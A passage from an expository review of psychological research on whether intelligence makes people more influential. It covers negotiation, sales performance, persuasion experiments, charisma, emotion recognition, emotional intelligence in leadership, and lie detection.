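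Schlegel and colleagues write that four earlier studies, including Barry and Friedman's and the round-robin study, all found a small positive relation between cognitive ability and joint gains. Elfenbein's review, *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, also concludes that intelligence and creativity help people reach agreements that benefit both sides. In that review, the best predictors of performance are positive expectations and feeling comfortable with negotiating, both of which people can change.

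Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects in field data than in laboratory studies. Laboratory exercises may understate the importance of personal characteristics because they last an hour or less and supply most of the relevant facts. A company buying another may spend months finding out what it is worth, which gives intelligent negotiators much more opportunity to use their ability. But the stronger effects could also come from how performance is measured, because field studies often have to rely on ratings of how well someone negotiates, and colleagues may give high ratings to anyone they consider intelligent or successful.

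Laboratory studies also leave out the choice of partner. Elfenbein (2021), in a later article also called *Individual differences in negotiation*, still describes the empirical results as relatively weak and suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to how the two negotiators' characteristics combine. Negotiators choose each other, form expectations of each other and react differently to the same behavior. An intelligent person may do well against someone who shares information and badly against someone who bluffs, but a single correlation between intelligence and results averages these cases together.

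A less able counterpart can also limit what a skilled negotiator achieves. Imai and Gelfand (2010) studied 124 American and East Asian negotiators and measured their cultural intelligence, the ability to deal with people from other cultures, a week before they met. Those who scored higher had longer exchanges of useful information, which led to higher joint profits, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. How much a pair exchanged depended more on the lower scorer than on the higher one, since a skilled negotiator cannot trade information with someone who doesn't respond. In Barry and Friedman's contract exercise, by contrast, one able person was enough to improve the deal, perhaps because one person can draft a clever clause mostly alone.

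### Better deals and power over the other side

Bargaining over a price is the closest of these tasks to getting people to act against their own interest, and intelligence hardly affects the results. Intelligence helps more with finding trades, but the other side accepts a good trade because it comes out ahead, as when an employer agrees to pay moving expenses in return for giving fewer vacation days.

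Creating value can still lead to influence in the long run. People have reason to return to a partner who leaves them better off, recommend that partner to others, and listen to their next proposal. A politician who can design a compromise that three parties all prefer may become indispensable to them without getting the better of any of them. One-off exercises between strangers cannot measure this influence because the relationship ends with the deal.

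Intelligent negotiators might also be able to take more than they do. Someone who knows what the other side wants most could threaten to withhold it, instead of giving it up for little in return. Participants in the experiments had instructions to do as well as they could for their own side, but many were probably reluctant to exploit a fellow student. In the round-robin study, people who cared most about their own results did better. It would be useful to know whether intelligence brings larger personal gains to selfish or ambitious people. Barry and Friedman checked whether ambitious targets changed the effects of personality, but did not report the same check for ability.

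Some tactics that win concessions seem to require little intelligence. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, combined earlier studies of emotion and found that negotiators who express negative emotions such as anger win more concessions and larger individual gains, but they lose trust, and others become less willing to work with them again. Sharma also found that assertiveness and compassion both predicted how effectively people negotiated, even after accounting for cognitive intelligence.

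The experiments also exclude some ways an intelligent person might gain an advantage. In the price exercise, the buyer's instructions set a limit of $35, and nothing the seller said could change it. A real seller might convince the buyer that the product will save $50 a unit, so that $40 looks like a bargain. A real seller could also find a second customer who will pay $30, and then refuse to accept less from the first. Intelligence seems likely to help with both, but an experiment that fixes each side's limit in advance cannot measure that benefit.

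## Salespeople and speakers in persuasion experiments

Working salespeople can change how much a customer is willing to pay, which the price exercise ruled out. Their sales records are probably the best long-run measure of persuasion available, and psychologists have compared them with intelligence test scores. On average, salespeople who score higher get better ratings from their managers but sell hardly any more.

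Few studies have directly tested whether more intelligent people are more persuasive. A direct experiment would give speakers an intelligence test, randomly assign listeners to them, and measure how much the listeners' opinions changed. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a large experiment of this kind. Researchers have more often measured a trait related to intelligence, such as enjoyment of thinking, or an outcome related to persuasion, such as how charismatic a speaker seems.

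### Managers' ratings and actual sales

In 1998 the psychologist Andrew Vinchur and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of what predicts salespeople's performance. They analyzed supervisors' ratings and objective sales figures separately, and found that cognitive ability predicted one much better than the other.

| Predictor | Correlation with managers' ratings | Correlation with sales |
|---|---|---|
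| General cognitive ability | .40 | .04 |
| Age | .26 | −.06 |
| Potency (the forceful, energetic side of extraversion) | .28 | .26 |
| Achievement (the ambitious side of conscientiousness) | .25 | .41 |

At these correlations, the more intelligent of two salespeople gets the better rating 63% of the time but sells more only 51% of the time.

Luck may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A person's sales depend partly on the territory, the price of the product and the state of the economy, and this noise weakens every correlation with sales. For noise alone to shrink the correlation from .40 to .04, lasting differences between salespeople would have to account for only about 1% of the variation in sales. No trait could then correlate above .10 with sales, but achievement correlates at .41.

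Managers may instead give too much credit to people who seem intelligent, for example because they speak well in meetings and write clear reports. Similarly, older salespeople get better ratings without selling more. If managers do this, intelligence gives salespeople some influence over their managers but not over customers. Managers may also be right to value things that sales figures leave out, such as training new colleagues or noticing that a client is about to leave. Either way, the .04 for sales is the better guide to how well intelligent people persuade customers. However, the ratings and sales figures probably come partly from different studies, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the people and products.

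Reviews differ on how well cognitive ability predicts salespeople's performance. A 1984 meta-analysis found that it was a particularly good predictor, but one from 2001 found almost no relation with objective sales. A later analysis covering 25 years of research found a coefficient of .23 for cognitive aptitude, close to the .22 that Sackett's group found for job performance in general. However, the later analysis combined several measures of performance, and the relation seems to depend heavily on which measure researchers use.

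### Whether ability helps only socially skilled sellers

An average near zero could mean that ability helps some sellers and hurts others. In *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008) proposed that ability improves sales only when the seller also has social skills.

Their first study covered all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising. The salespeople took a 20-minute test of reasoning with abstract figures and rated their own social competence on items such as "I deal effectively with people". The company supplied each person's sales for the previous year minus their sales target, to allow for differences between regions. Those with higher test scores sold slightly less relative to their targets (r = −.16). Given sampling error, the true correlation is probably between −.30 and −.01.

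The second study covered 107 salespeople from 31 Dutch firms, in industries such as banking, pharmaceuticals and IT, who sold complex products to other businesses. Some firms would not release sales figures, so managers rated each person's sales against the company average and were told to base the rating on the sales data. Ability had a correlation of .01 with these ratings, well below Vinchur's .40 for managers' ratings. The gap fits the idea that managers usually rate intelligent salespeople higher for something other than their sales. The comparison is rough, because a sample of 107 cannot rule out an observed correlation as high as .20.

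To test whether social competence matters, Verbeke and colleagues let the effect of ability depend on it:

performance = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*AS* + other influences

Here *A* is ability and *S* is social competence, both in standard deviations from the average. One extra standard deviation of ability changes performance by *b*₁ + *b*₃*S*, which is −.06 + .24*S* with the published coefficients from the first study and −.01 + .24*S* with those from the second. Greater ability went with better performance for someone one standard deviation above average in social competence (.18 and .23) and with worse performance for someone one standard deviation below (−.30 and −.25).

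The table shows the performance that the coefficients predict for sellers one standard deviation above or below average on each trait, with everything else at the average.

| Ability | Social competence | Sales, first study | Managers' ratings, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +.19 | +.40 |
| High | Low | −.31 | −.42 |
| Low | High | −.17 | −.06 |
| Low | Low | +.29 | +.08 |

Verbeke and colleagues conclude that sellers with high cognitive ability perform best if they are socially competent and worst if they are not. The second study supports both claims. In the first study, able sellers with low social competence do perform worst, but the coefficients imply that sellers low on both traits perform slightly better than those high on both. Verbeke and colleagues suggest that customers do not feel threatened by the low-scoring sellers and so talk openly about their needs. They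 offered this explanation only after seeing the result, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that social skill helps people sell.

The combination of ability and social competence explained only another 2% of the variation in sales in the first study and 7% of the variation in ratings in the second. Such effects are hard to estimate with so few people, but finding the same one in two different groups makes a fluke less likely. A more serious problem is that people rated their own social competence. Someone who claims to deal well with others may be confident rather than skilled, so ratings by customers would have been better evidence.

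The reason ability might reduce sales is also uncertain. Verbeke and colleagues think some able sellers give explanations their customers can't follow, or leave them too embarrassed to ask questions. This resembles Simonton's theory that people resist leaders they can't understand. In the first study, ability also went with lower sales among salespeople who liked to devise their own solutions, as one would expect if their ideas were too elaborate for buyers of advertising space. That pattern did not recur in the second study, where the products were more complex. The researchers did not ask customers in either study what they had understood.

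If companies promote their able and socially skilled sellers into management, ability could also look less useful for selling than it is. Promotion can have the same effect among middle managers.

### Which partner prevails in a discussion

A sale also depends on the product, the price and how many customers the seller contacts. Discussion experiments remove these influences by giving two people the same problem and opposing views. Shestowsky, Wegener and Fabrigar (1998), in *Need for Cognition and Interpersonal Influence*, used this approach to study need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys and seeks out hard thinking. It is a preference measured by questionnaire, not an ability, although people who score higher on it also tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests.

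Purdue News' *Thinkers enjoy added influence* (1998) describes an exercise in which 74 students acted as jurors in a civil case about an airline's liability for a plane accident. The researchers paired students high in need for cognition with students lower in it. The members of each pair read different legal analyses without knowing it, one favoring the airline and the other favoring the opposing side. Each pair then had to agree on a verdict.

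The initial view of the partner with more need for cognition better predicted the pair's verdict. Students with less need for cognition were twice as likely to accept their partner's view as their partner was to accept theirs. They also rated their partners as more effective persuaders with more valid arguments.

If one partner always gives way, "twice as likely" means the more thoughtful partner prevails in two thirds of pairs. A correlation of .50 would produce that share in randomly chosen pairs. But the researchers chose partners who differed in need for cognition, so the correlation across all students would be lower. With only 74 students, and so at most 37 pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

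The result may reflect resistance as much as persuasion. When two people must reach a joint verdict and one refuses to change position, that person's view will prevail even if the other isn't convinced. People who enjoy thinking tend to hold firmer opinions because they have thought about them more, and Purdue News reports that fewer of them changed their minds. Asking both students for their private opinions after the discussion would help show whether a partner had been convinced or had merely given in.

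Ninety psychology students in Madrid later took a harder test in groups of four or eight. Each student ranked nine things that might help people pass exams, such as attending class, and the group then had 20 minutes to agree on a single ranking. Students higher in need for cognition, or enjoyment of thinking, tried harder to persuade the others and offered more arguments. But the others did not find them significantly more persuasive, and their influence on the final ranking was not significantly greater. Groups whose members were higher in need for cognition also agreed on fewer of the nine items.

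Part of the reason may be that thoughtful students in Madrid often faced other thoughtful students who disagreed with them, whereas those in the American experiment always faced someone who enjoyed thinking less. If so, need for cognition makes people more influential mainly when others have less of it. In the groups of eight, students higher in need for cognition were also less liked, which may have reduced their support.

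### Fitting a message to the listener

Having more arguments helps little if they don't matter to the listener. Starting in the 1970s, the communication researchers Jesse Delia, Barbara O'Keefe and Brant Burleson studied how people adapt their arguments to others. They linked this to cognitive complexity, by which they meant how many distinctions someone draws between people's personalities and behavior. They usually measured it by asking people to describe acquaintances in their own words and counting the separate qualities mentioned. Someone who calls a colleague "nice" scores lower than someone who describes the colleague as generous with time, nervous around strangers and quick to forgive.

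In one experiment, participants wrote persuasive messages to an imaginary person and gave a reason for each argument they used. The researchers counted the arguments and scored how much the reasons took that person's situation into account. For example, a tenant who wants a neighbor to turn down loud music could ask, or point out that turning it down will keep the landlord from ending the neighbor's lease. The second appeal shows more adaptation because it is based on what the neighbor wants. Participants with greater cognitive complexity used more arguments and adapted them better to the recipient.

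Cognitive complexity in this sense differs from general intelligence, and researchers in this tradition report that it has little relation to IQ. Critics suspect that the measure partly rewards people for writing a lot. The experiment did not measure persuasion, because the recipient was imaginary. It suggests only that people who think about others in more detail write messages that trained coders consider better adapted.

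### Mental speed and charisma

Speakers may also gain influence through charisma, which two groups of researchers have linked to mental abilities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies of groups of friends, 417 people in all, by the psychologist William von Hippel and his colleagues. Participants took intelligence and personality tests and answered 30 easy questions, such as naming a precious gem, as fast as they could. In the second study, they also did timed visual tasks. Their friends rated how charismatic, funny and quick-witted they were.

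Faster participants received higher charisma ratings, even after the researchers controlled for IQ and personality. According to *fast thinkers are more charismatic*, a Harvard Business Review interview with von Hippel, fast participants could name a gem in 400 milliseconds, while slow ones took more than 900. IQ did not predict charisma once the researchers controlled for speed. Intelligence may still contribute by making people quicker, because mental speed is related to IQ.

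The charisma score included friends' ratings of how quick-witted the person was, so some link with mental speed was almost guaranteed. Speed did not predict social skills such as handling conflict and interpreting other people's feelings. The score was also based on friends' impressions, and friends may find someone funny without taking that person's advice on how to vote.

Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Charisma is a costly signal*, measured speakers' behavior rather than their friends' impressions of them. Charismatic speakers communicate symbolically, using devices such as metaphors and stories, and the theory holds that intelligent people find this easier. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence produced 7.9% more of these signals in a sample of 1,998 people from the general population, and 11.0% more in a sample of 134 public service leaders. For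 41 US presidents, three estimates ranged from 5.7% to 12.2%, although their intelligence can only be inferred from historical sources. *Validating the charisma-intelligence link*, from CORD, a research center at Arizona State University, calls the study the first large, independent test of whether charisma is related to objective intelligence.

A percentage increase does not show how closely two traits are related, because the correlation also depends on how much the scores vary. A 7.9% increase implies a correlation of about .20 if the standard deviation of speakers' charisma scores is 40% of the average, but above .50 if it is 15%. Akstinaite and colleagues describe the relation as strong. Personality was not related to charisma in the two studies that measured it, even though extraversion predicts leadership better than intelligence does.

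John Antonakis worked on both this research and the study in which ratings of managers peaked near an IQ of 120. Both findings can be true, because an intelligent manager may use more metaphors and still be harder to follow.

In a dissertation that pools experiments, Hausfeld found that charismatic signaling improved listeners' evaluations of a leader by .20 standard deviations and increased donations by .13 standard deviations. These effects are equivalent to correlations of about .10 and .06. Even if intelligence correlated .50 with charismatic signaling, charismatic signaling would account for a correlation of only about .03 between intelligence and the donations a speaker attracts. This assumes that speakers naturally differ in charismatic signaling about as much as the experimenters made them differ.

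In one field experiment, workers who heard a charismatic motivational speech produced about 17% more than workers who heard a plainer one. The researchers supplied both speeches, so the experiment shows the effect of a good speech but not who could write one. In an experiment with 34 middle managers and a study of 41 MBA participants, training in charismatic techniques raised ratings of charisma by an average of .62 standard deviations. A less intelligent speaker with training or a good speechwriter could therefore make up much of the difference.

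### How much persuaders differ

Intelligence can matter only as much as skill at persuasion does. If all canvassers changed about the same number of minds, the most intelligent one could not do much better than the rest. Intelligence could matter more if some canvassers consistently changed many more minds than others.

In Verbeke's advertising company, sales relative to target had a standard deviation of about €25,800, so two randomly chosen salespeople would differ by about €29,000 on average if the figures were normally distributed. We can't tell from a single year's results how much of this difference was due to skill. Researchers would need to check whether the same people did well year after year with comparable customers, much as the round-robin study did for negotiators. For canvassers and debaters, estimates of lasting differences in persuasiveness are hard to find.

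An invented example shows how such differences limit what a study can find. Suppose canvassers persuade 10% of the people they talk to, on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so most succeed between 6% and 14% of the time. Suppose also that intelligence correlates .30 with the true success rate.

The outcome of a single conversation is mostly chance, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The correlation between a canvasser's intelligence and the outcome of one conversation is therefore

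.30 × 2/30 = .02

Averaging over 100 conversations reduces the chance variation to 3 percentage points and raises the correlation between intelligence and the observed success rate to .17. With 1,000 conversations, the correlation reaches .27. An experiment in which each speaker addresses one listener could easily fail to detect the correlation, even though intelligence in this example matters as much for persuasion as it seems to for leadership.

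The benefit would still be small in absolute terms. A canvasser with an IQ of 130 would have an expected success rate of 11.2%, compared with 10% for one with an IQ of 100, which is 12 more people persuaded per 1,000 conversations. If true success rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points instead of 2, the same correlation would mean a difference of 36 people per 1,000 conversations.

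### The listener's intelligence

Persuasion also depends on who is listening. In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a message has to pass two tests. The listener must first receive it, which means paying attention and understanding it, and must then yield to it. The chance of persuasion is the product of the two:

P(persuaded) = P(receives the message) × P(yields, having received it)

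Intelligence should have opposite effects on the two parts. More intelligent listeners follow an argument more easily, but they are also better at finding its flaws and thinking of replies. The overall effect depends on how difficult the message is, as the invented figures in the table illustrate.

| Listener's IQ | Yields if the message gets through | Slogan: understands → persuaded | Newspaper article: understands → persuaded | Technical report: understands → persuaded |
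|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 70% | 90% → 63% | 30% → 21% | 5% → 4% |
| 100 | 50% | 95% → 48% | 60% → 30% | 20% → 10% |
| 115 | 30% | 100% → 30% | 90% → 27% | 60% → 18% |

Nearly everyone understands the slogan, so the least intelligent listeners are the easiest to persuade. Only the more intelligent listeners can follow the technical report, so they are persuaded most often despite their resistance. The article is most effective with listeners of near-average intelligence. If *z* is the listener's distance from the average in standard deviations, the figures for the article follow (.6 + .3*z*)(.5 − .2*z*). This product is largest at *z* = .25, an IQ of about 104.

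In a 1992 meta-analysis testing predictions from McGuire's model, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people of lower intelligence were easier to influence than people of higher intelligence. For self-esteem, which McGuire expected to work in a similar way, people at moderate levels were the easiest to influence. The result for intelligence resembles the model's prediction for simple messages such as slogans. Experimenters usually write messages that participants can understand, so differences in resistance would matter more than differences in comprehension. Political or commercial messages about complicated subjects could give a different result.

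These findings concern the intelligence of the person being persuaded, so they do not show that intelligent people are good at persuading others. They do suggest that a speaker's success depends partly on the audience's intelligence. If intelligent listeners resist more, a speaker's advantage may depend on the difference between the speaker's ability and the listener's, as it may in the discussion experiments. Sales studies that test only the seller cannot detect this.

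Listeners who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while those who do not may go by simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. A speaker who reasons well should therefore have the greatest advantage with an attentive audience. Careful thought also makes a new opinion more likely to last, so persuading one skeptical, attentive listener may be worth more than winning quick agreement from several others.

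McGuire's model suggests that an intelligent speaker could be more persuasive by explaining things more simply or by finding better reasons. In the example, if the technical report were as easy to understand as the slogan and just as convincing as before, it would persuade 48% of average listeners instead of 10%. Among listeners with an IQ of 115, the share would rise only from 18% to 30%, because most of them already understood the report. If better reasons made these listeners twice as likely to yield, 36% of them would accept the report even in its original, difficult form.

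## Intelligence and the ability to read other people

A speaker needs some idea of what a listener wants and feels to choose reasons that matter to them. If intelligent people are better at working this out, they could be influential even without rank or charm. Intelligent people are somewhat better at recognizing emotions, with a correlation of about .2. But people of all kinds are poor at spotting lies, and intelligent people seem no more inclined than anyone else to manipulate others.

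### What counts as a right answer

Designers of emotion recognition tests have to decide which answers are right, although no one can directly check what another person feels.

One solution is to use actors and count the emotion they meant to express as the right answer. In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) used a short version of the test from the Swiss negotiation study. The actors speak in an invented language, and people choose the word that best describes each actor's emotion. With 42 clips and 14 emotions to choose from, random guessing would get about three clips right.

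The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test uses photographs of the area around a person's eyes. According to *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence*, each picture comes with four words, such as "irritated", "sarcastic", "worried" and "friendly", and only one is correct. The pictures came from magazines, so the test's designers could not know what the people were feeling and relied on agreement among judges.

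The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) scores each answer by the proportion of a reference group that chose it, which can penalize very perceptive people. If a face shows a trace of contempt that only 20% of the reference group noticed, while 70% thought it was neutral, someone who sees the contempt gets 0.20 points and someone who answers "neutral" gets 0.70. Schlegel and colleagues add that most people's scores bunch together near the top, so the test cannot distinguish good readers of emotion from excellent ones.

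None of these tests is much like a real conversation, in which people often hide their feelings and the observer has to notice them while thinking of what to say next. But an observer in real life may know the other person well.

### How closely emotion recognition follows intelligence

Several meta-analyses have pooled the correlations between intelligence and tests of the ability to read other people. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman included only studies that used the MSCEIT, Nora Murphy and Judith Hall relied mostly on studies from the 1970s or earlier, and Baker and colleagues looked at the Eyes Test. The largest analysis, from 2020, covered many kinds of emotion recognition test.

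| Meta-analysis | What people judged | Data | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Newman (2010) | Emotions, scored by popularity of the answer | 21 studies | .10 |
| Murphy and Hall (2011) | Emotions | 11 samples | .22 |
| Baker and colleagues (2014) | Mental states, from photographs of eyes | 77 correlations, 3,583 people | .24 |
| The 2020 analysis | Emotions | 133 samples, 471 correlations | .19 |

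If intelligence and the ability to read emotions correlate at .19, the more intelligent of two people will also read emotions better 56% of the time. Someone with an IQ of 130 would, on average, read emotions better than about 65% of people.

Measurement error makes the relation look weaker than it is. When people take the Eyes Test twice, their two scores correlate between .63 and .83. Correcting for this would raise Baker's .24 to between .26 and .30. The 2020 analysis also found higher correlations for tests that were more reliable, covered more emotions, or showed face, voice and body together. These tests are closer to ordinary life than still photographs are, so .19 may be slightly too low for face-to-face encounters. Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of .26 in the Swiss sample of 214 young adults who watched the actors, after accounting for gender. Women did better on the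 emotion test and men on the reasoning test, which would otherwise have lowered the correlation.

Some of the correlation could come from vocabulary. A person who is unsure what "sarcastic" means may recognize the expression and still choose the wrong word. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, gave 42 college students the Eyes Test, a short IQ test and a test of memory for faces. Verbal IQ predicted Eyes Test scores, but memory for faces did not. Similarly, Völker (2020) found that 188 students' ability to recognize, understand and manage emotions was related mainly to general knowledge, verbal fluency and knowledge of word meanings.

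Vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the larger analyses found that nonverbal ability matters too. *The Association Between Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Performance* (Peñuelas-Calvo, Sareen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Baker's meta-analysis found equal contributions from verbal and nonverbal intelligence. The 2020 analysis also found similar correlations for reasoning, knowledge, memory, spatial ability and mental speed. It found no relation with academic measures such as SAT scores, which is odd because the SAT is closely related to intelligence. Range restriction may be responsible if most of those studies each tested students at a single college, who would have similar SAT scores.

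Sharp senses also seem to help. Schlegel and colleagues showed people two flashes of light and asked which lasted longer, making the difference smaller after each correct answer. People who could detect smaller differences also recognized emotions better (r = .23, after accounting for gender), and this skill explained some of the differences in emotion recognition that the reasoning test did not. An expression may last only a fraction of a second, and an observer who misses it cannot reason about it.

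Some people may use reasoning to make up for a lack of intuition. Peñuelas-Calvo and colleagues tested 84 children and adolescents with Asperger syndrome, a form of autism that often makes emotions hard to recognize. After they accounted for age, IQ correlated .34 with Eyes Test scores. Nonverbal reasoning was the only part of the IQ test that predicted the scores independently of the other parts. The researchers suggest that these children may work out expressions the way they would solve any other problem. Their earlier meta-analysis found that autistic children with higher IQs tended to score lower, but it included few studies.

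Emotion recognition cannot account for much of intelligence's effect on influence. Intelligence correlates .19 with both leader emergence and emotion recognition. If intelligence helped people emerge as leaders only by helping them read emotions, emotion recognition would have to correlate 1 with leader emergence, meaning that groups always chose the best reader of emotions. Even if the true correlation between intelligence and emotion recognition is .30, emotion recognition would have to correlate .63 with leader emergence. That is higher than the correlation found so far between any trait and leadership, except perhaps for general impressions such as charisma.

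A realistic figure is probably much smaller. *Reading your Counterpart* (Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues, 2007) found that people who recognize emotions well consistently perform better at work and similar tasks, though performance was mostly measured by other people's ratings. The skill also helped sellers in a bargaining exercise. If emotion recognition correlated .20 with influence, it would account for a correlation of only about .04 between intelligence and influence.

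### Whether emotional intelligence is a kind of intelligence

Emotional intelligence, as many psychologists use the term, consists mainly of recognizing emotions, understanding what causes them, and managing them in oneself and in others. Psychologists disagree about whether these skills form a single ability, and whether that ability belongs with the ones that IQ tests measure.

Carolyn MacCann and colleagues tried to settle the second question in 2014. The standard model of intelligence places several broad abilities beneath *g*, such as reasoning with unfamiliar problems (fluid intelligence) and using acquired knowledge (crystallized intelligence). MacCann's group gave 688 students the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence, along with a range of other ability tests, and compared several models of how the scores were related. The best-fitting model treated emotional intelligence as another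 broad ability beneath *g*.

All the emotion scores came from one much-criticized test, so the result might have reflected that test's peculiarities. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people. Scores on the three emotion tests correlated .50 with one another on average, and .38 with scores on two intelligence tests. The same model again fitted the data well, and in it emotional intelligence correlated .70 with *g*, almost as high as the .74 for fluid intelligence.

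The .70 is much higher than the correlations from the meta-analyses, partly because it describes abilities with all measurement error removed. It also has a narrower meaning than it seems to. To get the model to work, Evans and colleagues had to assume that *g* fully explained crystallized intelligence, which they measured with a single verbal reasoning test. In effect, *g* in their model is verbal reasoning. A short calculation shows what .70 becomes in ordinary test scores. The three emotional skills correlated .88 on average with emotional intelligence, and the reliabilities of the Eyes Test and the verbal reasoning test were .59 and .81. The model therefore implies a correlation between those two tests of roughly

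.70 × .88 × √(.59 × .81) ≈ .43

The observed correlation was .39, still well above Baker's .24 for the same kind of emotion test. One possible reason is that everyone took the tests online, without supervision, as part of a set of questionnaires lasting about an hour. People who stopped paying attention would do badly on every test, which would raise all the correlations.

Evans and colleagues also found that a model with no *g*, in which five separate abilities correlate, fitted about equally well, so their data can be explained without placing emotional intelligence under *g*. The emotional skills were related to ordinary intelligence, but more closely to one another. A meta-analysis of 87 studies similarly supports a distinction between abilities for reasoning about people and abilities for reasoning about things. The two overlap, but someone can be much better at one than the other.

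These findings apply only to emotional intelligence measured by tests with right and wrong answers. Many studies instead ask people to rate their own. In *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior*, tested emotional intelligence correlated .35 with verbal reasoning but only .12 with self-ratings. People evidently have little idea how well they read others, so a result from one measure may not hold for the other.

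### Whether emotional intelligence helps leaders

Business writers often claim that emotional intelligence matters more for leaders than IQ does. John Antonakis, who led the study of ratings and managers' IQs, has long doubted that emotional intelligence adds anything. In a 2009 exchange of letters with two of its supporters, he said a convincing study should use a reasonably large sample, correct for measurement error, and show that emotional intelligence predicts leadership after accounting for general intelligence and a thorough measure of personality. In 2015 he wrote that the best predictors of leadership were "still good old IQ and personality".

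*Does leadership still not need emotional intelligence?* (Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues, 2021), a second exchange between supporters and critics, reviewed the evidence from the following decade. The three supporters cited meta-analyses in which subordinates of more emotionally intelligent leaders performed better (r = .41) and were more satisfied with their jobs (r = .24). They also pointed out that critics hold emotional intelligence to a standard that IQ might not meet. Intelligence correlates only .17 with leadership, and the supporters knew of no meta-analysis linking a leader's intelligence to individual subordinates' performance.

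The three critics replied that the high correlations come mostly from poor measurement. Two of them had pooled 62 samples in 2010 and found that emotional intelligence and leadership correlated at .59 when leaders described both themselves, but only .12 when different people supplied the two measures. For transformational leadership, which includes inspiring people, the correlation was .13 across all measures and .05 for ability tests. Reliably detecting a correlation of .05 would take more than 3,000 people, and the studies the supporters had singled out were much smaller.

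Part of the problem is that some questionnaires ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I am a self-motivating person" or "I fight with people". The first concerns motivation more than emotion. The second describes behavior that emotional intelligence is supposed to help prevent, so a questionnaire that includes it will predict aggression almost by definition.

The critics also objected to how researchers control for personality, often using questionnaires with as few as ten questions. Suppose, for example, that extraversion correlates .30 with leadership, and that a new "emotional intelligence" scale measures only extraversion. The new scale has a reliability of .80, and the short personality questionnaire has a reliability of .60. If a researcher uses both to predict leadership, the standardized coefficient is .21 for the new scale and .09 for the questionnaire. The new scale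 appears to add a great deal beyond personality only because it measures the same trait more accurately.

Relative weights analysis, a popular technique, can also be misleading. It divides the explained variation among overlapping predictors, and supporters have taken a large share as proof that emotional intelligence contributes something new. The critics tried it on four hypothetical traits that predict an outcome equally well, plus a fifth score that was the sum of the four. The fifth score received the largest share, 22.5%, even though it contained no new information. In one meta-analysis of subordinates' job satisfaction, tested emotional intelligence had a relative weight of 3.5%, but adding it to the other predictors explained only another 0.2% of the variation.

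The supporters answered that no measure in the social sciences is perfect, including IQ tests, and that some of the meta-analyses were more careful than the critics acknowledged. But the critics have a strong case against the large correlations, since a drop from .59 to .12 when someone else does the rating is hard to explain in any other way. The critics accept that recognizing and controlling emotions matters at work, but they object to combining these separate skills in one score. They also think too much sensitivity may harm a leader, who could be distracted or inhibited by other people's feelings.

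The critics knew of no study that met Antonakis's standard. A more recent review, *Emotional intelligence and leader outcomes* (2025), suggests that the benefits of emotional intelligence may be broader than researchers had assumed. But the review could not establish cause and effect, and it describes whether emotional intelligence is a distinct ability as an open question.

*Being Smart Is Not Enough* agrees with Antonakis's view that intelligence and personality both matter. It reports that "socio-emotional skills" improve predictions based on cognitive ability, but by this it means the Big Five personality traits and people's interests in types of work, not emotional intelligence. In one of its two studies besides the one of business leaders, 231 students took an ability test and reported their interests, and two years later said whether they intended to become leaders or entrepreneurs.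 Ability predicted both intentions. An interest in enterprising and social work explained a further 15% of the variation in the intention to lead and 9% in the intention to start a business. In the other study, of 155 people, ability predicted who was an entrepreneur but not how well entrepreneurs performed. Personality explained a further 7% of the variation in who was an entrepreneur and 18% in performance.

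### Manipulation and lies

A person who understands others well can use that understanding to exploit them. Psychologists call three exploitative traits the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (cynical scheming), narcissism (a grand sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more exploitative because they can avoid the usual consequences, such as damaged relationships. The opposite hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others to compensate for what they can't achieve by ability.

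Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested both ideas in a 2013 meta-analysis of 48 samples and found no meaningful relation between general intelligence and any of the three traits. A later meta-analysis of psychopathy alone found a slight tendency for more psychopathic people to be less intelligent. These results concern how inclined people are to manipulate others. Intelligent people might still be better at deceiving someone when they choose to, which a personality questionnaire would not measure.

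Intelligence could also protect people from manipulation if it helped them notice lies, but people differ too little in this ability for intelligence to make much difference. In experiments where people watch strangers make true and false statements, they judge correctly about 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. In 2008, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo analyzed 247 samples to measure how much individuals differ. Once they removed the variation due to luck, the standard deviation in the percentage of lies people detected was less than one percentage point.

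Luck alone can make some people look gifted at detecting lies. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 statements, and each person has a 54% chance of being right on each one. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the best of them would probably get around 80% right. On another 20 statements, that person would most likely score near 54%.

People differ so little in their ability to detect lies that intelligence cannot matter much. Even if intelligence completely determined this ability, a person with an IQ of 130 would be right at most about 56% of the time. However, the judges in these experiments had to rely on how a stranger looked and sounded. Outside the laboratory, people can compare a story with other evidence, ask further questions or wait for the truth to come out, and reasoning ability seems much more likely to help with that.

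Bond and DePaulo found larger differences among the people being judged than among the judges. Some people seem honest whether or not they are telling the truth, and others seem dishonest even when they are sincere. How credible the liar seemed affected the outcome more than any other difference between people, including the judge's skill or willingness to trust. Researchers studying whether intelligence helps people deceive would therefore do best to test the liars' intelligence. A clever liar might invent a more consistent story, but much of credibility may come from a person's face and manner.

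### People who make teams better

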